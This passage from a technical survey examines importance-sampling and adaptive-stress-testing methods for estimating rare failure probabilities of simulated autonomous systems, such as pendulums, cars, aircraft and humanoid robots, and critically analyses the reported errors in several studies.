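When failure distributions are complicated, it can help to use a more flexible proposal or to transform the problem so that a simple proposal fits it better. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*. They trained a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that maps a complicated distribution to a standard Gaussian. They then ran the cross-entropy method both on the original simulation outcomes and in the flow's Gaussian space.

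The three systems were a wheeled robot that randomly reverses its turn partway through a run, a racing car drifting round a corner, and an F-16 with random errors in its starting state.

| System | Where the proposal was fitted | Density | Coverage | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | Original space | 0.97 | 0.38 | −3.4 |
| Wheeled robot | Flow's space | 0.98 | 0.79 | −3.4 |
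| Racing car | Original space | 1.01 | 0.56 | −12.3 |
| Racing car | Flow's space | 1.06 | 0.81 | −8.4 |
| F-16 | Original space | 0.12 | 0.02 | −22.9 |
| F-16 | Flow's space | 0.67 | 0.59 | 32.5 |

On the wheeled robot, the original method produces typical failures with normal likelihoods but misses more than half of the reference set. A tester who checked only density or likelihood would see nothing wrong. On the racing car, density is again close to 1, although the samples are about 4 nats less likely than those from the flow's space. (The log-likelihoods include safe samples as well as failures, so they describe the whole proposal.)

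On the F-16, the original method performs poorly on every measure. Its samples are about 55 nats less likely than those from the flow's space, and they represent only 2% of the reference failures. It also used an average of 895,000 samples before stopping. The failure probability in this test was 0.43%, so plain Monte Carlo would have found about 3,800 true failures with the same number of samples.

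These differences may come partly from how Kruse and colleagues define failure during the search. They enclose known failures in an ellipsoid and treat everything inside it as a failure. An ellipsoid drawn in the original space covers different outcomes from one drawn in the flow's space, so the two versions don't search for exactly the same events.

### Rewarding likelihood directly

Adaptive stress testing discourages unlikely failures by making improbable disturbances costly. In the standard form that Moss and colleagues describe, the adversary that chooses the disturbances receives the following rewards:

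- the logarithm of the transition's probability at each ordinary step
- minus the miss distance d at the end of a run that did not fail
- a constant, usually 0, at the end of a run that failed

The total reward of a failing run is therefore essentially its log-likelihood. The penalty for near misses steers the search towards failures, and the log-likelihood then steers it towards the most likely failure.

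On the lunar lander, Delecki and colleagues report a high failure rate for adaptive stress testing but a coverage below 0.5, meaning that more than half of the reference failures had no sampled failure nearby. This isn't a fault in the technique, since a search for the single most likely failure is supposed to be narrow. But it shows that a search that rewards likelihood can produce a sample with a high proportion of failures and still miss most of the reference set.

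In their flight-path experiment, Moss and colleagues compared the methods by likelihood instead of density and coverage. A failure was a turn in the predicted path whose reported length differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its angle and radius. The testers controlled the wind and the positions of the waypoints between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Adaptive stress testing found 4,394 failures in 5,000 runs, compared with 24 for the cross-entropy method and 5 for plain Monte Carlo. Another 5,000 routes drawn from a database of real flight procedures produced no failures.

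In the table of results, the cross-entropy failures have a relative likelihood of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ and those from adaptive stress testing have one of 13.1, with the Monte Carlo failures set to 1. The printed formula is a ratio of log-likelihoods, which could hardly be as small as the first figure, so the figures make more sense as ratios of likelihoods. If so, the cross-entropy failures were about 369 nats less likely than the Monte Carlo failures, and the adaptive stress testing failures were about 2.6 nats more likely.

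The paper leaves unclear how much of the 369-nat gap comes from the hand-set starting proposal. It gives the nominal distance between waypoints a mean of 50 nautical miles and a spread of 30, which could be a standard deviation or a variance. If 30 is a standard deviation, moving all 12 waypoints to about 1 nautical mile apart lowers the log-likelihood by only about 10 nats. If it is a variance, as the paper's wording suggests, the move lowers it by more than 400 nats and could explain the whole gap. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how refitting affects likelihood.

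The 4,394 failures are also less varied than one might expect from their number. Many failures in the experiment arose from two identical waypoints in a row, and Moss and colleagues note that some may differ only slightly from one another. They had only five Monte Carlo failures for comparison, too few to measure coverage usefully.

Their reward also differs from the standard one. It adds the log-likelihood and severity of a run, then multiplies the total by 100 if the run failed. This raises the score of a severe failure. But if the log-likelihood of a mild failure is negative enough to outweigh its severity, the total is negative, and multiplying it by 100 puts the score far below that of a near miss. The search therefore favours failures that are severe as well as likely, and may miss mild ones that happen more often.

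### The gap in evidence for trained policies

None of the controllers in these comparisons was trained by reinforcement learning. The cars follow fixed driving rules, the pendulum and lander have hand-designed controllers, and the F-16 has a conventional autopilot. The cross-entropy method treats the controller as a black box, so the same problems can arise with a trained network. But a network may fail in more scattered ways than a simple rule does, and the results from the southern branch of the intersection suggest that a single Gaussian would then fit the failures even less well.

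In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) tested a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to balance a pendulum, but did not include a cross-entropy baseline. They searched for failures with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that uses gradients, here computed through both the simulator and the network. About 98% of its samples were failures, compared with 0.3% of ordinary runs. The average log-likelihood for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was −24.7, about 6 nats below the −18.4 average for failures found by plain Monte Carlo.

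Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is meant to sample from the failure distribution, so the two averages should be nearly equal. The difference could come from the small reference set, which had about 30 failures, or from sampling the two directions of fall in the wrong proportions. The sampled falls had an average log-likelihood of −28.1 in one direction and −17.4 in the other, which implies that about two-thirds were in the less likely direction. The researchers ran ten searches from different starting points. If each search tends to stay on one side, the proportions depend on where the searches began rather than on how often the pendulum falls each way.

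More recent work includes larger trained policies but doesn't measure realism against a reference set. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in systems that include a four-legged robot and a robot arm controlled by a language-conditioned policy. They measured diversity by the distances between failures. A widely scattered sample scores high on this measure whether or not its failures are typical of ordinary operation.

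Collecting a reference set for such systems would take a great deal of computing time. One simulated run of the robot arm takes about 83 seconds. If the arm failed once in 10,000 runs, collecting 1,000 failures by plain Monte Carlo would take about 26 years on a single machine.

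## Errors in estimated probabilities, and proposals that react to the state

A proposal that draws every disturbance from the same distribution can't make strong disturbances more likely only in the states where they matter. Corso and colleagues made the distribution depend on the state and measured how much closer the estimate came to the true failure probability. Delecki and colleagues later did the same with a different method of fitting the proposal. Both studies use a state-independent cross-entropy proposal as a baseline, so they also measure how wrong that method's estimates can be.

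### A pendulum that can fall either way

In the first study, a simple hand-written controller tries to keep an inverted pendulum upright for 20 steps of 0.05 seconds. A random torque disturbs the pendulum at every step, and it can fall to the left or the right. In one version, the torque takes one of five values, and each of the two strongest has a probability of 1.6%. In the other, the torque follows a Gaussian distribution. Corso and colleagues ran five million ordinary simulations to get a reference value of μ for each version: 2.53 × 10⁻⁵ with discrete torques and 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ with continuous ones.

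Each method then had 50,000 runs, enough for plain Monte Carlo to produce about one fall. The researchers repeated every experiment ten times and averaged the relative error, (μ̂ − μ)/μ, with its sign to show whether a method tends to estimate too high or too low. They also averaged its absolute value to show how far off a typical estimate is.

The cross-entropy baseline's estimates were on average 51% too low on the discrete task and 52% too low on the continuous one. Plain Monte Carlo did worse, with estimates off by about 100% on average.

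Corso and colleagues suggest two possible causes, a missed direction and an overly wide proposal. A missed direction fits the results on the continuous task better, because the ten errors had a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points. A proposal that always finds only one of two equally likely directions would give about half of μ every time, whereas an overly wide proposal should give much more scattered estimates. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a rare event can happen in four equally likely ways and the estimate settles at a quarter of the true value, with only a small reported error. On the discrete task the standard deviation was 14 points, so the cause there is less clear.

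### Reinforcing the disturbances in likely failures

The first of the two new methods is policy-gradient adaptive importance sampling. Its proposal is a small neural network that takes the pendulum's angle, its angular velocity and the time, and returns a distribution for the next torque. It works as follows:

1. Train the network to imitate the nominal distribution, so that the first weights are close to 1.
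2. Draw 200 runs from the current proposal and compute the score and weight of each.
3. Set the threshold γ_k from the elite fraction, never above γ, as in the cross-entropy method.
4. Adjust the network by gradient descent so as to increase Σᵢ wᵢ · 1{f(τᵢ) ≥ γ_k} · Σₜ ln q_θ(xₜ | sₜ₋₁).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the 50,000 runs are used up, then estimate μ from all of them.

The expression in step 4 is the cross-entropy method's weighted fit, except that q_θ now depends on the state. The name comes from policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which makes an action more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. Here the reward is the run's importance weight if the run reached the threshold, and zero otherwise. A torque that contributed to a fall becomes more probable in states like the one where it occurred, rather than at every step.

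Some standard refinements of policy gradients don't carry over. Reinforcement learning usually credits an action only with the rewards that come after it, but an importance weight is a product over the whole run and can't be divided up this way. Another common refinement is to subtract a learned baseline, here the estimated chance of failing from each state. With one proposal on the discrete task, subtracting the baseline raised the average size of the error from 22% to 88%. Corso and colleagues suggest that the network represented such tiny probabilities poorly. Step 1 helped in most cases, and reduced the error in the same setting from 41% to 22%.

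The second method, value-based adaptive importance sampling, learns those tiny probabilities and builds the proposal from them. Let V(s) be the chance of failing from state s under nominal conditions, and Q(s, x) the chance of failing once disturbance x has occurred there. The best proposal is then

q*(x | s) = d(x | s) · Q(s, x) / V(s)

A disturbance that doubles the chance of failure should thus occur twice as often as in ordinary operation. For the robot on the two-step beam, V is 0.0001 at the start and Q is 0.01 after a first gust, so the formula gives the first gust a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 1. The second gust also gets a probability of 1, which agrees with the failure distribution q*.

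The formula assumes that each disturbance fully determines the next state. Q(s, x) is then V of that next state, so when the tester multiplies the formula over a run, the intermediate values of V cancel and leave p(τ) · 1{f(τ) ≥ γ} / μ, the failure distribution q*. A proposal that depends on the state can therefore match q* exactly in principle, however many ways of failing there are. In practice V and Q are unknown, so the value-based method trains a network to predict Q from its own predictions one step later, and reuses stored runs to reduce the amount of simulation.

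### Several proposals at once

For continuous torques, both methods use a Gaussian whose mean and spread depend on the state, which has only one peak in any given state. Corso and colleagues therefore also tested two and four proposals at a time. To combine the runs, they use multiple importance sampling, which weights every run against the average of all M proposals:

w(τ) = p(τ) / [ (1/M) · Σ q⁽ᵐ⁾(τ) ]

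Suppose the two-sided robot has one proposal with a mean push of 0.85 and another with a mean of −0.85. If the rightward proposal happens to produce a fall to the left with a sum of −20, that fall has a weight of about 2 × 10¹¹ when the weight is computed using the rightward proposal alone. Using the average of the two proposals' densities, the weight is only 0.0007, because the leftward proposal produces such falls often. To average over M proposals, the tester has to compute M densities for every run.

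The table gives the average signed error on the pendulum:

| Method | Discrete, 1 proposal | Discrete, 2 | Discrete, 4 | Continuous, 1 proposal | Continuous, 2 | Continuous, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −51% | −62% | −50% | −52% | −25% | −5% |
| Policy gradient | +13% | +18% | +11% | −51% | −4% | +2% |
| Value-based | −30% | +6% | +27% | −56% | −19% | −20% |

On the continuous task, reacting to the state did not help the policy-gradient method when it had only one proposal. Its estimates were 51% too low, about the same as the baseline's. A second proposal halved the baseline's bias, and two proposals that depended on the state nearly removed it. With discrete torques, one state-dependent proposal was enough, perhaps because it can raise the probabilities of strong torques in both directions at once.

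With four proposals on the continuous task, the cross-entropy estimates were 5% too low on average, but a typical estimate was off by 34%. The typical error was 10% for the policy-gradient method with two proposals, and at least 30% throughout for the value-based method. Training pushed each of the value-based method's two proposals to cover both directions, which Corso and colleagues attribute to the proposals sharing stored runs.

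The reference values also limit how small an error the experiment can detect. Five million runs of the discrete task contain about 127 falls, so the reference value is uncertain by about 9%. With four proposals, the policy-gradient estimates had an average error of +11% and an average absolute error of 11%, so they were evidently all too high. A reference value that happened to be too low would explain most of this error.

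### Fitting the proposal to a set of kept runs

The policy-gradient method still relies on a weighted fit, which can depend on a few runs when the proposal is far from q*. Delecki and colleagues instead maintain a set of runs that gradually comes to resemble the failure distribution, so the fit can weight them equally. Kroese and colleagues did something similar for their 80 yes-or-no variables, but their technique needed an explicit score function, while the method of Delecki and colleagues needs only complete simulated runs.

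Its first ingredient is a smoothed version of the failure indicator, which lets near misses count. Delecki and colleagues replace the indicator during learning with

S(τ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(f(τ) − γ)/β))

and set β to 0.01. This equals one half at the threshold, approaches 1 above it and drops steeply below it. A run that falls short of the threshold by 0.05 gets about 0.007, and one that falls short by 0.1 gets about 0.00005. Both are safe, but the closer one counts for about 150 times as much, so the smoothing plays the part of the moving threshold.

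The learning then goes as follows:

1. Draw a set of runs from a proposal that imitates the nominal distribution.
2. Draw an equally large batch of new runs from the current proposal, and pair each with a run in the set.
3. For both runs in a pair, compute v = p(τ) · S(τ) / q(τ). Replace the old run with the new one with probability min(1, v_new/v_old).
4. Fit the network to the updated set by gradient descent, counting every run equally.
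5. After a fixed number of rounds, estimate μ from all the runs drawn, using ordinary weights and the real failure threshold.

Step 3 is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. If the proposal is fixed, repeating this step makes the set's distribution approach the nominal distribution multiplied by S, which is close to q*. The smoothing affects only the learning, because the final estimate uses the real threshold.

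The rule also tends to keep rare kinds of failure in the set. Suppose the two-sided robot's proposal has drifted to the right, but the set still contains one fall to the left. That fall has a very large weight under the proposal, so a new fall to the right almost never replaces it, and the next fit still includes it. The cross-entropy method instead fits each proposal to a new batch, so it can permanently lose a direction in a single round.

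This protection requires the tester to recompute an old run's v under the current proposal. The paper's formula does this, but its pseudo-code keeps the v from the round in which the run was drawn, so a programmer should follow the formula. Under the pseudo-code, a near miss from an early round might keep a v of 0.007, because early proposals are close to p and p/q is about 1. A real failure from a later round could have a weight of only 0.00005, and would then replace that near miss less than 1% of the time.

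### Errors on four systems

Delecki and colleagues tested this method on the same pendulum and on three longer problems. At a simulated crosswalk, the tester controls a pedestrian's acceleration and the car's perception of the pedestrian. In an aircraft encounter, the tester controls how fast an intruding aircraft climbs or descends. The F-16 problem uses the ground-avoidance system with errors in its measurements, and the aircraft this time starts at 578 feet with its nose 27 degrees down. Each method again had 50,000 runs and ten repetitions, and the reference values came from ten million ordinary runs.

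The table gives the average signed error in percent, followed by its standard deviation over the ten repetitions:

| System | Steps | Disturbances per run | μ | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | Policy gradient | Kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 20 | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | −39 ± 99 | −54 ± 5 | −41 ± 28 | −4 ± 6 |
| Crosswalk | 100 | 500 | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | +15 ± 36 | −22 ± 11 | −26 ± 55 | −2 ± 13 |
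| Aircraft encounter | 40 | 40 | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | +30 ± 55 | −18 ± 50 | −91 ± 10 | −5 ± 27 |
| F-16 | 200 | 1,200 | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | +39 ± 88 | +63 ± 175 | −91 ± 45 | +6 ± 10 |

On the pendulum, the baseline again gives about half of μ with very little spread, as expected from its one-sided proposal. The kept-set method removes nearly all of this error with a single Gaussian for each state. Corso and colleagues' policy-gradient method used the same kind of proposal, but its estimate was still 51% too low, so the improvement seems to come from the fitting. The learned network pushes the pendulum the way it is already leaning, so one Gaussian can produce falls to both sides.

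The baseline's average error was smaller in the aircraft encounter and at the crosswalk. But its typical error at the crosswalk was 22%, only slightly lower than plain Monte Carlo's 28%.

The F-16 result shows that the cross-entropy method doesn't always underestimate the failure probability. Its average error there is positive, but the standard deviation over ten repetitions is 175%, so the average is uncertain by about 55 percentage points and is compatible with no bias. The large spread must come from a few big overestimates, probably caused by heavily weighted failures. The typical error was 113%, compared with 74% for plain Monte Carlo, so the altered distribution made the estimate worse in this case.

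The policy-gradient method has typical errors of 91% on the aircraft encounter and 94% on the F-16, little better than the 100% error of an estimate of zero. Delecki and colleagues attribute this to the high variance of its weighted fit, which they say prevents the method from handling long runs or many disturbances. That can't be the whole explanation, because the aircraft encounter has only 40 disturbances in total.

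The kept-set method has the smallest typical error on every system (6%, 9%, 18% and 9%). Delecki and colleagues conclude that its error is at most half that of the baselines, but in the aircraft encounter its error is 18%, compared with 26% for a baseline. The pendulum's reference value is uncertain by about 7%, so the method's true error there may be slightly lower than the figure in the table.

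### Other measurements of the same problem

Kruse and colleagues also measured estimation errors when they compared cross-entropy proposals in the original space of outcomes with proposals in a normalizing flow's Gaussian space. In the original space, the estimates were 92% too low for the wheeled robot, 96% too low for the racing car and practically 100% too low for the F-16. In the flow's space, the errors were +46%, −4% and −61%. (The AAAI conference version of the paper, which gives these errors, also reports a density of only 0.48 for the robot's original-space proposal, not 0.97.)

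The F-16 has random errors only in its starting state, so a proposal can perform badly even without a long chain of disturbances. In the flow's space, the repeated F-16 estimates agreed closely, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points around an error of −61%. A tester who judged the method by this agreement would have been confident in a value less than half the true one.

In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) applied a state-dependent cross-entropy proposal to a much rarer failure. Their car follows another at 70 km/h and has to brake when the car in front stops. At each of 100 steps, its obstacle detector either detects the other car or misses it, and a crash requires a long series of misses. The proposal is a small network that takes the distance between the cars and returns the probability of detection.

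With so many steps, the weights differed so much that the fit could stall at an intermediate threshold. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore raised each weight to the power 0.1 during learning, which turns a ratio of 10²⁰ into a ratio of 100. The fit then counts samples more equally, so the weights do less to keep it from favoring unlikely failures. Innes and Ramamoorthy used the full weights for the final estimate.

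They compared the result with a sampler that ignores the state and detects the car half the time at every step:

| Sampler | Runs | Crashes | Average log-likelihood of crashes | Estimate of μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 10,000 | 0 | – | 0 |
| State-independent, 50% detection | 100 | 77 | −200 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| State-independent, 50% detection | 1,000 | 748 | −178 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
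| State-dependent cross-entropy | 100 | 52 | −42 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The state-independent sampler produces crashes more often than the learned proposal, but its estimate of the crash probability is 33 orders of magnitude lower. With ten times as many runs, its estimate rises about 18,000-fold but is still far below the learned proposal's. Too few samples typically lead to underestimates like these, as *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) also shows. The learned proposal avoids this by leaving detection almost unchanged while the cars are far apart and lowering it only as they get close.

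This comparison shows how much worse a sampler can do when it ignores the state, but the 50% sampler was set by hand, not trained with the cross-entropy method. The state-dependent estimate is also unverified, since a probability near 10⁻¹⁵ is far too small to check with plain Monte Carlo. Its standard error was 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, about three-quarters of the estimate. Two other ways of scoring near misses gave estimates of 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

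### From the likeliest failure to a probability

Adaptive stress testing already trains a policy that reacts to the state, but it aims for the likeliest failure and gives no failure probability. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, turned such a policy into a proposal. Their work at NASA's Ames Research Center later became known as reinforcement-learning-informed sampling. At each step, the tester draws an ordinary disturbance and, with probability 1 − ε, adds the disturbance that the trained policy recommends for the current state. If ordinary disturbances average zero, the proposal is

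q(x | s) = ε · d(x) + (1 − ε) · d(x − π*(s))

where π*(s) is the policy's recommendation. The first term prevents any single step from contributing a factor above 1/ε to the weight. With ε = 0.05 that limit is 20, but over ten steps the limit on the whole weight is 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³.

They tested this on a simulated aircraft that drifts sideways in gusts for ten steps as it approaches a runway. The aircraft doesn't correct its course, so the exact failure probability is known to be 4.02 × 10⁻¹³. After 25,000 training episodes and ten million sampled runs, the estimate was 3.25 × 10⁻¹³, which is 19% too low. Its computed standard error was 42% of the estimate.

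The true uncertainty is much larger, because the method alters the gusts but not the aircraft's random starting position. In a typical real failure, the aircraft starts more than five standard deviations from the centre line, which happens about once in 12 million runs. Even with ten million runs, the starting positions alone give the estimate a relative error of about 300%, so the 19% was partly luck. Lipkis and Agogino warn that partly trained policies consistently give underestimates, and that accuracy falls over long runs.

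The method has also found failures in a test of ACAS sXu, a collision-avoidance system for small drones. Lipkis and Agogino report that the trained policy produced a near-collision in 97% of encounters. This is a failure rate r, and they give no estimate of μ.

Their 2025 paper, *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, drops importance sampling because of its unstable weights. The trained policy now supplies only a first failure, from which Markov chain Monte Carlo moves to others by small random changes. These samples approximate q*, but they don't reveal μ by themselves. To find it, Lipkis and Agogino connect the nominal distribution to the failure distribution through a series of intermediate ones:

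q_λ(τ) ∝ p(τ) · e^(−λ·b·D(τ))

Here D is the closest that the run came to failure, b is a constant that sets the scale, and λ, which the paper writes as −1/ln θ, controls how heavily the formula penalises safe runs. At λ = 0, q_λ is the nominal distribution, and as λ grows without limit, only failures remain. The logarithm of μ is then minus the integral, over all λ, of the average of b · D under q_λ. This technique, *path sampling*, averages distances instead of importance weights, so no single run can dominate the estimate as one with a huge weight can.

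In a test with a drone that randomly loses altitude over five steps, the true value of ln μ was −25.34 and the estimate was −25.48, which makes the estimated probability about 13% too low. The computed standard error was 0.575, or a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates of ln μ were on average about 0.7 standard errors too high, which is the opposite direction from the error in the 2023 paper. The estimate took ten million simulated runs, although the problem has only five random numbers.

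A second test used a hovering drone whose controller contains a sign error that switches off its corrections along four diagonal corridors. Ten million ordinary runs produced no failures, while the new method produced many. The paper doesn't report a probability for this case. The Markov chain accepts only failing runs, so it may not move easily between corridors, and its samples could then depend on where it started.

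### Limits of these experiments

All of these results come from simulators in which the tester can control every disturbance and knows its nominal probability. He and colleagues describe the same kind of product of per-step weights for evaluating the four-legged robot Go2's control policy, which fails in about one run in 2,800. They consider a budget of 50 trials on the physical robot, in which ordinary testing would find no failure about 98% of the time.

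The number of disturbances per step is another limit. Corso and colleagues report that both of their methods failed in early experiments with high-dimensional disturbances, and they suspect that simple Gaussians are too limited for such problems. Among the systems tested here with a state-dependent proposal, the F-16 has the most disturbances per step, with six measurement errors, while a camera image with independent noise in each pixel would have thousands.

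Even a perfect proposal gives the failure probability only for the disturbances that the tester assumed. For the one-sided robot with 25 pushes, making every push 10% stronger raises μ from 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. A 10% mistake in the disturbance model would therefore change the result more than fourfold, a larger error than the factor of two from missing one of the pendulum's two directions.

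## Where the method's estimates can be relied on

The cross-entropy method estimates some failure probabilities accurately. Its error was about 3% on the five-link network and about 7% for the robot that falls only to the right. In both cases the proposal had 25 parameters or fewer, the fit kept the importance weights, and the threshold stopped at γ. The failures also formed a single region, which one simple distribution could cover. Tests of realistic systems often break at least one of these conditions, so later work either restricts what the proposal may change or alters how the method fits the proposal.

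### Highway driving

In 2016, Kim and Kochenderfer used the method to estimate the risk of aircraft collisions. Other researchers applied it to simple simulations of lane changes and car-following. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, by O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, extended it to a whole driving system, including a neural network that steers from camera images.

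The simulated road is a 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California, which the car under test shares with five others. The score is the shortest time to collision during the run, where time to collision is the time left before impact if the vehicles kept moving as they were. A run counts as dangerous if this score drops to a small fraction of a second.

The proposal controls the cars' starting positions, headings and speeds, and how the other drivers behave. To model those drivers, the researchers trained several neural networks to imitate recorded traffic. They described the variation among the networks with a Gaussian over the 404 parameters of the last layer, and the simulator draws a new set of parameters for each run. The proposal therefore covers more than 400 random numbers, all fixed before the run begins, but it can hardly change how most of them are distributed. The researchers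 let the mean of each network parameter shift by at most 0.01 and did not let its spread change. These limits kept the importance weights numerically stable and the drivers realistic.

The learned proposal produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs as plain Monte Carlo for a policy that drives by lidar, and up to 18 times as many for the camera-based policy. The simulator also runs faster than real time on many processors at once, which brings the total advantage over road testing to between 10 and 300 times per processor.

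These gains are small beside those of less restricted proposals. At the strictest threshold, the lidar policy had a dangerous run about once in 80,000, so even a tenfold increase raises the rate only to one in 8,000. The elite fraction was 1%, which implies that the moving threshold never reached γ. The speed-up also leaves out the runs used for learning. The lidar policy required 100 rounds of 5,000 runs before a final batch of 100,000. The camera-based policy required fewer, with 20 rounds of 1,000 runs before a final batch of 50,000.

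The table gives the estimated probabilities in units of 10⁻⁵, with their standard errors. The estimates in the third and fourth columns come from final batches of the same size.

| Policy | Threshold (seconds) | Cross-entropy | Plain Monte Carlo | Plain Monte Carlo, 1.3 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 0.14 | 2.0 ± 0.9 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 1.2 ± 0.3 |
| Lidar | 0.15 | 6.6 ± 1.5 | 10.0 ± 3.2 | 8.1 ± 0.8 |
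| Lidar | 0.19 | 108 ± 10 | 132 ± 12 | 133 ± 3 |
| Lidar | 0.20 | 164 ± 14 | 185 ± 14 | 186 ± 4 |
| Camera | 0.22 | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 4.6 | – |
| Camera | 0.23 | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 20.6 ± 6.2 | – |
| Camera | 0.24 | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 43.2 ± 9.0 | – |
| Camera | 0.25 | 45 ± 14 | 68 ± 11 | – |

For the lidar policy, three of the four cross-entropy estimates are 12% to 19% below those from the long reference run. For the camera-based policy, all four are below the plain Monte Carlo estimates, by 33% to 56%. Most of these gaps are within the statistical noise, and the estimates at different thresholds come from the same runs, so they are not independent evidence. Still, a proposal distribution that undersampled some failures would produce the same pattern. The paper calls its camera estimates better calibrated than plain Monte Carlo, but the table shows only that their standard errors are mostly smaller.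 Checking calibration would require a long reference run, and there is none for the camera-based policy.

The estimate's variance can be infinite even with the limits on the proposal. The nominal starting positions follow a Beta(2, 2) distribution, whose density falls to zero at both ends of its range. The proposal could use any Beta distribution with parameters between 1.5 and 7. Once a parameter reaches 4, the proposal's density falls to zero so quickly at one end that the estimate's variance is infinite if runs starting near that end can fail. The learned starting distributions had about half the nominal variance, which is possible within these limits only if a parameter exceeds 4. The practical effect is probably small, because few ordinary runs start so close to the ends.

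O'Kelly and colleagues also use the nominal probabilities to rank the dangerous runs, so that engineers can fix the likeliest problems first. A search that only finds crashes can't do this. But ranking single runs by density is unreliable with so many random numbers. For 404 Gaussian parameters, the log-density varies by about 14 nats from run to run by chance alone, so two nearly identical crashes can rank far apart. Sorting the failures into kinds, such as sideswipes and rear-end collisions, is more informative. Adding up the importance weights for each kind and dividing by the total number of runs estimates the probability of that kind of failure.

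### Predicting which starts lead to failure

Uesato and colleagues also searched over conditions fixed before the run, but they rejected the cross-entropy method because their only outcome was whether the humanoid fell. The median humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes, and they judged that fitting a proposal distribution to its falls would take far more episodes than training the humanoid had.

They trained their failure predictor on weaker versions of the same agent instead, using data already collected during training. Its inputs are the starting pose, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the policy at that stage. To explain why this can work, they suppose that the chance of a fall is the difficulty of the pose multiplied by the weakness of the agent. If an early version falls 100 times as often as the final one, it gives the predictor 100 times as many falls for learning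 which poses are difficult. The predictor may badly misjudge how weak the final agent is, but that error multiplies every prediction by the same factor and cancels when the tester turns the predictions into a proposal. The approach fails if the final agent falls in ways that earlier versions did not.

To find a failure, the tester draws 10,000 poses, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent falls. This reduced the testing needed by a median factor of 3,100 across five humanoids, and by a median factor of 198 in a driving game, where the starting condition is the shape of the track. For the median humanoid, the expected time to find a fall dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler search, which replays the starts that led to failures during training, took a median of about 10,000 episodes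 on the humanoids. For one of the five, none of those starts still caused a fall.

Estimating μ requires a more even choice of poses, in proportion to √f*(x) · p(x), where f*(x) is again the chance of a fall from pose x. The square root comes from the variance of the estimate, which depends on the sum over all poses of

p(x)² · f*(x) / q(x)

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that this is smallest when q is proportional to p · √f*.

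Suppose a tenth of all poses are awkward and lead to a fall 1% of the time, and the rest lead to one 0.01% of the time. The square-root rule draws awkward poses in 53% of runs and needs a third as many runs as plain Monte Carlo. Sampling in proportion to f* itself would need as many runs as plain Monte Carlo. It would draw awkward poses in 92% of runs, so a fall from an ordinary pose would be rare and have 100 times the weight of a fall from an awkward one. In general, sampling in proportion to f* helps only if some poses can never lead to a fall.

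Besides the 34-fold saving on the humanoid, this proposal reduced the number of episodes needed for the driving agent from 11,000 to 750, with the same accuracy. According to the paper, the estimate will often be too low if the predictor underrates the risk of some dangerous starting conditions, but this should be uncommon because a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overrate the risk.

They also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of a humanoid saved at different stages of training. In plain Monte Carlo testing, 36 of them never fell, so those could not be ranked. The version chosen with the predictor-based estimates fell less than a third as often as the one chosen with plain Monte Carlo. The last version was not necessarily the safest, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

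### Low estimates with small error bars

A poorly chosen family of proposals can make an estimate half the true value while its error bar stays small. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* on a problem with two random inputs and two separate failure regions. They knew the shape of both regions, so they could build a good proposal by hand and compute the true probability, which was as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴ in one case. The cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian found only one region. Its estimates were about 50% too low, yet the relative error computed from the samples was mostly below 5%. With a mixture of two Gaussians, the same method was accurate.

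They also prove a more general result for a single standard Gaussian input, where the system fails if the input is above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3. The proposal is a Gaussian centred on γ. Unless the number of runs grows extremely fast with γ, the estimate approaches the probability of the upper region alone, and the error computed from the batch stays moderate.

How much this matters depends on k. With γ = 4, the estimate is half the true value if k = 1, as for the two-sided robot. If k = 0.75, the missed region starts at −3 and is far more likely than the one found, so the true value is about 44 times the estimate. If k = 2, the missed region has negligible probability and barely affects the estimate.

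In a second test, a car follows another whose driver changes acceleration at random 15 times in a minute. The single-Gaussian estimates were again steady, but lower than those from a mixture of 64 Gaussians. Arief and colleagues did not know the true value for this problem, but inferred from the comparison that the single Gaussian underestimates it.

Their remedy is to compute an upper bound on μ instead of μ itself:

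1. Use samples from the cross-entropy method to train a neural network that separates failing disturbances from safe ones.
2. Make the network more cautious, until it labels a disturbance safe only if the simulator has survived another that was at least as strong in every component.
3. Search the region that the network labels as failing for its most likely points, and place a Gaussian on each.
4. Use this mixture to estimate the probability of the whole region by importance sampling.

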